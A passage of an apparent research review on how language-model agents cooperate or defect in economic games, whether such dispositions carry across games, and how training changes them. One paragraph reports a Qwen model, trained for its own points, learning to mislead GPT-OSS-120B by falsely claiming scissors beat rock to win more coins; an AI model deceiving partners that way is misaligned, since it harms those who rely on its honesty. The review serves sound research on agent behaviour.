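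Two later studies applied the method to newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar tested four Western models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and four Chinese models in a sequel, *Not a Monolith* (2026). The table shows how often the aggressive type took over a population that began with four players of each type. If strategy made no difference, this would happen 33% of the time.

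| Model | Plain prompt | Story prompt | Plain prompt, then self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Aggressive strategies did worse than chance in every case. Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that cooperative strategies won more populations than neutral or aggressive ones in 10 of the 12 Western cases and 6 of the 12 Chinese ones. That difference means little, because neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones and the two often won nearly the same number of populations.

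Each Western model turned its own descriptions into code, so a model might look less aggressive only because it programmed its aggressive strategies badly. Zúñiga Bolívar tried to remove this confound in the sequel by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code for the Chinese models. As a check, DeepSeek V4 recoded about a tenth of the strategies. Cooperative wins rose from 6 to 9, and the rate of aggressive takeovers for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the plain prompt rose from 9% to 13%. Zúñiga Bolívar regards the takeover results as robust to the choice of coder, but the check can't establish that because it left about nine tenths of the code unchanged.

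He concludes from the plain-prompt results that Qwen and Kimi resist aggression while DeepSeek and GLM are prone to it. This grouping does not hold under the story prompt, where DeepSeek has the lowest takeover rate of the four, or when noise is added. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, aggressive takeovers rose for all eight models, and Qwen3-Max's rate under the plain prompt rose from 1%, the lowest in the table, to 44%. An accidental defection can set off retaliation between two strategies that would otherwise have cooperated throughout, which removes their advantage over aggressive ones.

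A model may also have a low takeover rate, and so look safely cooperative, mainly because its aggressive strategies are ineffective. The aggressive strategies that Qwen3-Max wrote under the plain prompt never cooperated, so the others soon stopped cooperating with them and they earned about 1 point a round. After self-criticism, its aggressive strategies earned between 1.8 and 2.5 points, and their takeover rate was 12%.

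### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups rather than pairs in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three 20-round games. The games were a public goods game, a game in which the group avoided a disaster if at least half its members contributed, and a game with a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows unless the players take too much. Players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

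A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the three models and two attitudes. After each generation of games, every user compared payoffs with one other and copied that user's choice with a probability given by the same formula as in the AI race simulation. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and β was 1, so a user who saw someone earning 0.2 more switched 55% of the time. This is a slight bias, but it had 2,000 generations to work. Welfare below is the total payoff as a share of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes:

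| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The worse results came from larger groups, not from the "hundreds" in the title, because the population had 512 users in both conditions and only group size changed. The mix of strategies varies more between small groups. If half of all users choose collective strategies, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, and its members will earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will practically never be entirely collective, so collective users nearly always share their gains with selfish ones who earn more.

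Larger groups also changed the incentives. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it among the group, so a player gets back half of each point contributed in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore loses nearly twice as much per point contributed in the larger group. Multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 would restore the original return and show how much of the collapse comes from group size alone.

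Collective players did not always do well in larger groups either. Without any selection, groups of four using Gemini's strategies managed the shared resource well in every mixture of selfish and collective players, but even all-collective groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these collapses are in tension with the cooperative outcomes in his own populations of 12, and leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the difference. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini, which appears in both experiments, suggest a different explanation. In the two-player games, the aggressive strategies it wrote under the plain prompt almost never cooperated, their opponents punished them, and they took over only 2% of the balanced populations without noise. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies made up 65% of the final population in the public goods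 game and 80% in the disaster game. Refusing to cooperate does badly when the other player can retaliate for 1,000 rounds, but it succeeds in a large anonymous group, where nobody can single out the free-rider.

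## Does behaviour in one game predict behaviour in another?

Behaviour in one game only partly predicts behaviour in another. In the largest study of the question, forecasts based on five to ten test scenarios explained about half of the variation in models' choices elsewhere. Skill carries over to new games very well, but willingness to cooperate carries over less reliably. Some of the strongest agreement between games comes from models that had the same instructions in both.

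### What a disposition has to show

A model's cooperation rate counts as evidence of a disposition only if it meets three conditions. Repeated measurements must give about the same rate. Models that cooperate more than others in one game must also do so in other games. The rates must also predict play in unseen games better than two simple guesses: that the model will do what the average model does, and that it will choose the move with the highest payoff for itself.

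Psychologists divide the first test into test-retest reliability, which means that the same test gives the same answer twice, and parallel-forms reliability, which means that two versions of a test agree. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured both with a gamble. They had models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, to find the guaranteed amount that a model valued as highly as the gamble.

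For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, this amount varied by less than 0.04 tokens between runs and barely changed with the prompt. For Claude Opus 5, it varied by 0.31 tokens between runs, and by as much as 1.46 depending on whether the offers appeared together or one at a time. Larger numbers in the paper's results mean more variation, so Opus was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

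Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value, which is 10 tokens for this gamble. If so, we may learn little about a particular model from a perfectly repeatable score, since the expected value alone would have predicted it. A forecast therefore has to be more accurate than assuming the model will choose the move with the highest payoff. Opus was the least steady of the four and also departed most from the expected value, by being more averse to risk.

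For the second test, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, offer explicit thresholds, which they applied to records of agents at work. A feature of behaviour counts as a trait if:

- two random halves of the data agree closely (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7);
- differences between models correlate across tasks at 0.3 or more on average;
- at least 10% of the variation lies between models rather than between runs of the same model.

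Only 79 of 318 features passed, although the thresholds are lenient. A feature can qualify with nine tenths of its variation inside individual models.

Models can also behave similarly in two games because the games share a format. In Li and Shirado's one-shot tests, most models cooperated at nearly the same rate in the prisoner's dilemma as in the public goods game, but a habit of picking the first option would have produced the same result.

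### Scoring a forecast

Researchers test a forecast on held-out data, meaning choices that they kept back when fitting the method. They often score it with R-squared (R²), which compares the forecast's errors with those of someone who guesses the overall average every time. The numbers in the following example are invented. A researcher has tested a model in a few games and forecasts its cooperation rate in four others:

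| Held-out game | Actual rate | Forecast | Average of other models | Best-paying move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| R² | | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The model's actual rates average 50%. Guessing 50% every time misses by 30, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points, and its squared errors add up to 2,000. The forecast misses by 20, 10, 20 and 10 points, and its squared errors add up to 1,000. R² is therefore 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than guessing 50% every time scores below zero.

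The forecast gives no evidence that this model has a disposition of its own. Its R² of 0.5 easily beats predicting that the model will choose the best-paying move, but assuming that the model behaves like all the others would have worked much better. The researcher has learned something about which games tend to produce cooperation.

### Forecasts from a few scenarios

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. After calibration on only 5 to 10 scenarios, which show how a particular model tends to choose, their method predicted held-out behaviour with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70.

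This result is useful because a developer could realistically run ten scenarios on every new version of a model. But the forecast leaves 49% of the variation unexplained, and because R² uses squared errors, its typical error at an R² of 0.51 is only 30% smaller than if it always guessed the average. If a model's cooperation rate typically differs from its average by 20 percentage points, the forecast will typically be off by 14 points, or by 11 at the best R² of 0.70.

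Some of the remaining variation may be chance, and the rest could come from features of the held-out scenarios that the calibration scenarios lacked. The abstract doesn't report how well one could predict each model's moves by assuming it plays like the average model or picks the highest-payoff move, so we can't tell from the 0.51 how much the method learned about each model and how much about the scenarios.

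Za and colleagues also found that an instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. The word is ambiguous in a prisoner's dilemma. It can mean choosing the move that gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, or recognising that two rational players will reach the same answer and so should both cooperate. Whatever the reason for the opposite effects, a ranking of models made without the instruction could reverse once a company adds it to a prompt. Even if each model reacts to the word consistently, a tester would have to measure that reaction separately.

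Another of their experiments tested why models seem to treat copies of themselves differently. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The models were therefore responding to how closely they expected the partner's choices to match their own, not to the partner's identity.

Cooperating can have the higher expected payoff when the partner is likely to make the same choice as the model. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner makes the same choice with probability *q*. A model that cooperates can expect 3*q* points, and one that defects can expect *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 5/7, about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because the model's choice doesn't cause the partner's, and defecting earns more whichever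 move the partner makes. A model that applies it consistently can cooperate fully in self-play and still defect against a partner it considers different.

The way language models respond to a partner's similarity in two-player games doesn't carry over easily to larger groups. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partners were to them. In two-player dilemmas, their play generally changed with the payoffs as a formal model predicted, and it fitted the predictions more closely when they reasoned for longer. GPT-4o was an exception, mixing cooperation and defection at every level of similarity. In a public goods game with more than two players, similarity was a much weaker basis for cooperation.

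### Separating aims from mistakes

A model that contributes little to a common pot may give little weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to plan ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) presents a method for estimating preferences and decision errors together, and tests whether the estimates from one game predict choices in another.

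The experiments used three two-player dilemmas: a public goods game, a game with a shared resource that could collapse, and a collective-risk dilemma, in which players might lose part of what they had kept if their joint contributions missed a threshold. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt included the scripted partner's rule. Choices also changed an environmental score that did not affect anyone's earnings.

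Let *X* be the model's earnings, *Y* the partner's and *E* the environmental score. Apart from a constant scale, the method assumes that a model values an outcome at

*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*.

Here *m* is the weight on money, *a* is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money (which the researchers call altruism), *q* is the weight on inequality, and *v* is the weight on the environment. Suppose that contributing a token costs the giver 0.5 and brings the partner 0.8, and that the giver cares only about money, their own and the partner's. Contributing is then worthwhile if 0.8*a* is more than 0.5(1 − *a*), so *a* must be above about 0.38.

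The second part of the method allows for imperfect choices. It gives better options a higher probability, but a player may also look only one round ahead, discount the future, repeat its last move or choose at random. A model that picked a number from 0 to 10 at random would contribute 5 on average and look moderately generous. The method can detect this because the random model wouldn't give more when giving reduced its own payoff by less.

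Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Without a persona, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in 15 separate, simple choice tests, such as dividing money. In all three games, however, their altruism fell close to zero. Short-sightedness can't fully explain the gap, because it persisted in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. A tester who used only the simple tests would have badly overestimated how much these models would give up for a partner.

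The researchers also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings or only about the environment. With these personas, the results carried over much better between games. Across personas, preferences estimated in one game matched those estimated in another about as well as the persona instructions did.

They also used the preferences and error rates fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without adjusting them. In most cases, these predicted the model's choices at least as accurately as a benchmark that acted optimally on the persona's stated priorities. Those fitted in the collective-risk dilemma predicted choices in other games best, perhaps because it combines a personal cost, as in the public goods game, with a collective loss that players can prevent.

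This agreement comes mostly from the personas. A model will probably give little in both games when told to be selfish and a lot in both when told to be generous, so the correlation between the games will be high even if the model has no tendency of its own. Personas also had a large effect in the AI race, where switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised every model's Unsafe rate by at least 50 percentage points.

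Without personas, the clearest agreement is that all three models showed almost no altruism in any of the games, as would a purely selfish player. A sharper test would be to give Gemma and Qwen the same persona and check whether the estimates for Gemma predict its play in a new game better than the estimates for Qwen do. If they don't, the method has measured the persona and revealed little about the model.

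### Two dimensions from five games

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, without personas. The models played five one-shot games, with 300 runs of each pairing. The games were chicken, the stag hunt, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce, a sealed-bid auction and a contest for battlefields.

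Mammadli and colleagues scored each model on seven habits from four of the games, such as how often it dared in chicken. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which the models differ most. Two dimensions accounted for 69% of the differences (43% and 26%), and the researchers interpret them as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, respectively.

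The first dimension makes some sense. Models at the competitive end tended to produce more than their rival, dare in chicken, bid high in the auction and avoid hunting the stag. This pattern also counts against a general appetite for risk. The researchers classify daring, bidding high and hunting the stag as signs of such an appetite, but on this dimension hunting the stag went with less daring and fewer high bids.

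The 69% is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only ten models and seven scores, two dimensions would capture roughly 60% of the differences even if the scores were unrelated. Some of the scores also overlap by design: one counts how often a model chose the stag, and another counts how often both players did. Zhao and colleagues guard against chance results by keeping a dimension only if it explains more than the corresponding dimension does in 95% of simulated random data sets.

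The two dimensions also summarise the same games that produced them, so they haven't been tested on anything new. The researchers could leave out chicken, work out each model's competitiveness from the other games, and check whether it predicts how often the model dares. Other models in the same family would be a poor guide to this, since Granite 4.1 8B dared 96% of the time, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

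Noise makes such comparisons harder. The researchers needed about 150 runs before the number of differences they could detect between models levelled off. To rank pairs of models correctly 95% of the time, they needed 20 runs in the market game and 200 in the battlefield game. The two-player AI race study had only ten races per model at each level of risk. If two games seem to give conflicting results for a model, the reason may just be too few runs.

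A consistent habit can also be something other than cooperativeness. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 models in six games. Several small ones, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers near the top of the scale almost regardless of the game:

| Game | Typical choice of these small models | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
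| Taking from a shared resource | 9.5–10.0 | Greedy |
| Effort, where the least effort sets the group's result | 9.9–10.0 | Cooperative |
| Paying to avert a disaster (fair share 1.25) | 8.7–9.8 | Extremely generous |

These models were predictable across games, but their choices would have suggested three contradictory attitudes to other players. The larger set of models also showed no uniform tendency to cooperate. In the effort game, 64% of results came within 20% of the best joint outcome, compared with fewer than 1% in the shared-resource game.

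### Trust games and centipede games

In a trust game, a sender can hand over some points, which the experimenter triples, and the receiver decides how many to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard on three versions of this game between November 2023 and January 2024. Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its play more than switching the chatbot or the version of the game.

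Ou and colleagues also report that the chatbots' reactions to their partners looked random rather than stable. This may be partly due to the method, because each chatbot played both sides of several games within a single query and so never had to respond to a separate player. All three chatbots are also long out of date.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy models expect people to be by feeding each model's answers into its next prompt until the answers settled. These expectations helped predict how the models reciprocated. Because both measurements came from the trust game, they are better evidence that a model behaves consistently within one game than that its behaviour carries over to another.

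The other study, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), identified a direction in a model's internal activity linked to giving in the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. It then pushed the activity along that direction in other games. In the trust game, this raised the average investment from 16.4% of the available money to 43.2%, while pushing the opposite way cut it to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good also moved in the expected directions.

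So giving in these games seems to depend on some of the same processes inside the model. But the experimenters induced the change, much as they would by assigning a persona. The result shows that generosity can rise in several games together. It doesn't show whether the model is about equally generous in all of them when nobody intervenes.

The best evidence for steady play without instructions comes from the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose to take or pass. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a pot that starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn. When a player takes, the game ends and that player gets 75% of the pot, while the other gets the rest. The first player gets 30 by taking at once, but 20 by passing to a partner who takes next. By backward induction, the first player should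 therefore take immediately, although three passes would raise the two shares from 30 and 10 to 120 and 40.

The researchers tested eight models on two versions of the game. If nobody took, the players got nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. Play differed much more between models than between the two versions or between two kinds of prompt. We would expect this if each model had its own disposition, but the two versions are only a weak test of that, since backward induction gives the same answer in both.

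Saponara and colleagues call three models highly rational because they nearly always took. Two of them, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, scored below 23% on a comprehension test about the game. These two played consistently, but they probably didn't understand the game well enough for their play to count as rational self-interest.

Consistent play by one version of a model also did not predict how a later version would play. GPT-5.1 always passed in the game with the equal split, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third turn onwards.

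The researchers also measured the models' social value orientation, the weight a player gives to another player's earnings relative to its own. In people, this score correlates with cooperation in the centipede game. In the models, it changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options, so it couldn't reliably explain their play. But when the prompt assigned an orientation, models given a more prosocial one generally stopped the game later. Abels and colleagues also found that assigned preferences carried over into play, while measured preferences did not.

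### Unfamiliar partners in ordinary language

All these games give players a fixed set of moves. The 2024 Concordia Contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used stories instead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: choosing a pub with others, haggling, forming a state, organising collective action by workers, and a reality show. Agents wrote in ordinary language what they were trying to do, and a program called the game master determined what happened.

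Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on held-out ones so that nobody could prepare for a particular partner or scenario. Each agent played in two kinds of group. In resident mode, its copies formed the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating with a minority of other players present. In visitor mode, it was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. The organisers ranked the agents, and the top five played one another in a final round.

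The scoring method rewards an agent according to the share of the whole group that cooperates, so an agent must also get others to cooperate to score well. The agents had moderate success at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. The cooperation rate in a matrix game doesn't measure persuasion or norm enforcement.

The contest is also weak evidence about whether a particular model is disposed to cooperate. Contestants submitted only the code around the language model, such as its memory and planning steps, so that nobody could win by buying access to a better model. They wrote that code to score well at cooperation, so when their agents failed at persuasion, the cause looks much more like a lack of ability than a lack of willingness.

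### Unable or unwilling?

Ability does carry over between games, at least among similar ones. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on 50 computer-generated betting games and used the results to predict their strength in ten new games, fixing the predictions before the models played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For ten card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. None of the cooperation studies above made advance predictions for games that no model had played.

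A model can score low on cooperation because it is playing for something other than the group's total, or because it can't find the moves that would raise that total. Instructing it to maximise the total helps tell these apart. If it then does well, it already had the ability. If it still does badly, it probably can't find the right moves.

An experiment by Abels and colleagues comes close to such a test. They told models to care only about the environment, so the estimated weight on the environment should have been 1 in every game. It averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models had the same instruction each time, so unwillingness to follow it is an unlikely cause of the low figure. They may have struggled to work out how much they could take without running down the stock. The estimate could also be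 inaccurate, because some games reveal a player's priorities less clearly than others.

A model may score high on cooperation only because it can't see what it would gain by defecting. Telling it to be selfish should expose this. In the payoff-scaling experiment, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when the penalties were small. Their cooperation there can't be taken as goodwill, and a forecast based on it would probably fail once the models understood the game.

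## Does training in a game change behaviour outside it?

Training a language model on one game often changes how it plays other games, and can change its answers to questionnaires and moral dilemmas. There is much less evidence on whether it changes how models do real work. One of the most distant transfers researchers have tested is from a team prisoner's dilemma to a simulated world in which agents trade food to survive.

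Training a model in one game and then checking its play in another is a stronger test than only observing how it plays both. If an untrained model cooperates in two games, both results may come from the same instruction or from a habit of picking the first option. If training a model to defect in one game makes it give away less money in another, the training must have changed something that affects both. That could be the weight the model gives to other players' points, or a cruder rule such as picking the largest number.

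Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Others use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers.

### Rewarding selfish play

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) rewarded a model for its own points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner, and the model learned to defect. They then had it play the dictator game and complete a test of social value orientation and the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, a personality test designed for people. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

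In the first two tests, the model chooses between amounts for itself and for someone else. A model that had only learned to pick the largest number for itself would look more selfish in both. The questionnaire has no payoffs, so that rule can't explain a change there, but the answers are only the model's descriptions of itself.

Two comparisons would help to interpret the result. A copy of the model trained for as long on an unrelated reward would show how much training of any kind changes such answers. A copy rewarded for its total score against a tit-for-tat partner should learn to cooperate. If that copy also became more selfish outside the game, the cause would be the pursuit of points; otherwise, it would more likely be practice at exploiting a partner.

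### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to make a model more moral. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called cooperation "action1" and defection "action2", and included only the previous round. Separate copies received different rewards:

| Reward | Score for each move |
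|---|---|
| Game | The model's own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Game and deontological | The model's own points, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated |

The names come from moral philosophy, where utilitarians judge an action by the total good it does and deontologists by whether it follows a moral rule. The model trained mainly with tit-for-tat and with a second copy of itself that was learning at the same time.

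The copy rewarded for its own points learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. This is poor play in a long game, because steady defection against tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round and steady cooperation earns 3. The reward for each move depended only on that round's points, so the training probably taught the model to be short-sighted as well as selfish. The deontological copy almost never defected after its partner had cooperated, and the utilitarian copy learned to cooperate. When the researchers replaced the selfish reward with a moral one halfway through training, the model partly unlearned its defection.

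Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the moves relabelled "action3" and "action4" and a partner that moved at random. The games included the stag hunt, chicken, and a coordination game in which the best joint result requires defecting. The deontological model rarely broke its rule in any of them. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in the game where cooperating lowered the players' combined payoff, which its training had rewarded.

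The payoffs in the training game explain this failure. Cooperating raises the combined total by 2 points whatever the partner does, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. "Maximise the total" and "always cooperate" therefore earn the same reward, so the training could not have taught the model the difference. Training on a mixture of games, some of which reward joint defection, would give the two strategies different rewards.

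The new labels were also an easier test than they seem, because the cooperative action still had the lower number. The utilitarian model could have passed by choosing the lower number, and the deontological model by repeating its partner's last action, without using the payoff table. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed. The researchers conclude that the models had learned fixed meanings for the two labels and couldn't reverse them.

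An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the training and test games were too similar to prove that a moral principle had carried over. They instead used written dilemmas from a set of 680 scenarios in which human annotators had disagreed about the right choice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reasoning and the choice that each moral framework would recommend. An and Du rewarded Qwen3 4B for matching both, then tested it on held-out scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, its alignment with utilitarianism rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training, and with deontology by 0.450 after deontological training.

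The scale can make a modest preference look large, depending on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, a model whose choices fitted one framework 10 percentage points better than each of the other two would score 0.79. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size. The held-back dilemmas were new to the model, but they had the same two-option format and source of labels as the training dilemmas. The study partly answers the objection, because it shows the training carrying over to new situations, though not to a new kind of task.

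### From economic games to cars and prices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether training carries over to situations less like the training games. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned the preferences of *homo moralis*, a theoretical player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

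In the standard theory, such a player gives weight *k* to the payoff it would get if the other player made the same choice, and weight 1 − *k* to its actual payoff. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3. Defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so the player cooperates when *k* is above one half.

The researchers first asked both versions about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in an accident. Both preferred to save more lives. But the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral version's answer stayed the same.

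They also had the models set prices in a repeated market with two sellers, using one prompt that invited collusion and another that stressed competition. The competitive price here is the Nash equilibrium price:

| Version | Prompt inviting collusion | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
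| Moral | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The moral version's low prices are good for customers, but they don't follow from the preference it was supposed to learn. A seller who considers what would happen if both sellers charged the same price should favour the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. The model may have also taken customers' interests into account, or it may have learned a general association with fairness. Either way, the training affected its prices, but not in the way we would expect from the theory behind it.

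Another version of the study, *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, reports that the fine-tuning also improved scores on tests of bias, needless refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed.

### When both players are learning

Cooperation can disappear in training even if nobody tries to make a model selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) rewarded each model for its own points while it played copies of itself. Open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in the three games tested.

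Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Defecting always scores higher than cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so training makes defection more likely. This training doesn't account for the partner, who is also learning and will soon cooperate less. Both players defect more often until they score lower than they did at the start.

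Piche and colleagues corrected this with a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better the result is than the average for comparable games. Let *A* be the advantage of a move for the model, *B* its advantage for the partner, and *H* the sum of the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to *A*. Advantage Alignment reinforces it according to

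*A* + *cHB*,

where *c* sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose *c* is 1, and a cooperative move takes 1 from the model and gives the partner 1, so *A* is −1 and *B* is 1. If the model has recently done well, with *H* at 2, the move scores −1 + 2 = 1 and becomes more likely. If it has done badly, with *H* at −2, the move scores −1 − 2 = −3 and becomes less likely. The method assumes that the partner will learn to repeat whatever earns it reward, so being generous after good rounds and tough after bad ones teaches the partner to cooperate. The method needs the partner's rewards during training, but the finished model plays without them.

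One of the test games, Trust-and-Split, involves dividing ten coins. In each round, a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a coin is worth 10 points or 1 point to each player. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less gives them all up, the average is 50. These are the average points per round for trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B:

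| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Defector with defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment model lost little to defectors and mostly cooperated with copies of itself. It also took advantage of partners who always cooperated, and it outscored them by more in a similar game without messages, earning 134 points to their 102.7. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the same training method made Olmo 3 7B produce malformed answers in all three attempts.

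Models rewarded for their own points learned very different behaviour depending on their training partner. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and it learned to mislead the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. An agent trained with the same kind of reward against the Advantage Alignment model, which retaliated, learned to cooperate. Piche and colleagues tested these models in the games they had trained on, so it is unknown whether either habit would carry over to another game.

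### Training the reasoning

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, trained a way of reasoning instead of rewarding particular moves. They had found that models often cooperate less when the prompt shows them more past rounds. To test whether a lack of forward-looking reasoning was responsible, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning from a public goods game, selecting examples that considered the long-term consequences. The cooperation rates below are from self-play with 80 past rounds visible:

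| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (the training game) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

This is a large change in three games that the model wasn't trained on. The moves had different labels in different games, so the model can't just have memorised the name of the cooperative option.

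However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, even though the researchers had selected them only for their style of reasoning. The model may have learned to cooperate whatever the circumstances. Self-play can't show whether it learned this or foresight, but a match against a persistent defector could, since a player with foresight should stop cooperating.

Training on ordinary tasks can change play too. Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at different stages of this process. When models could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last 2, cooperation in six games fell by about 1 percentage point for the base models. The same change lowered cooperation by about 8 points for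 models that had completed the first stage of further training, and by about 11 for those that had completed the second.

The trained models also cooperated less overall. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained ones about 10%. The base models may have been choosing almost at random, since their rate stayed between 53% and 54% even when the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half. Some of the drop could therefore come from the trained models responding more to the payoffs, rather than from assistant training making them selfish. That can't be the whole explanation, because in several other games the base models cooperated well over half the time.

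### From a team game to a trading world

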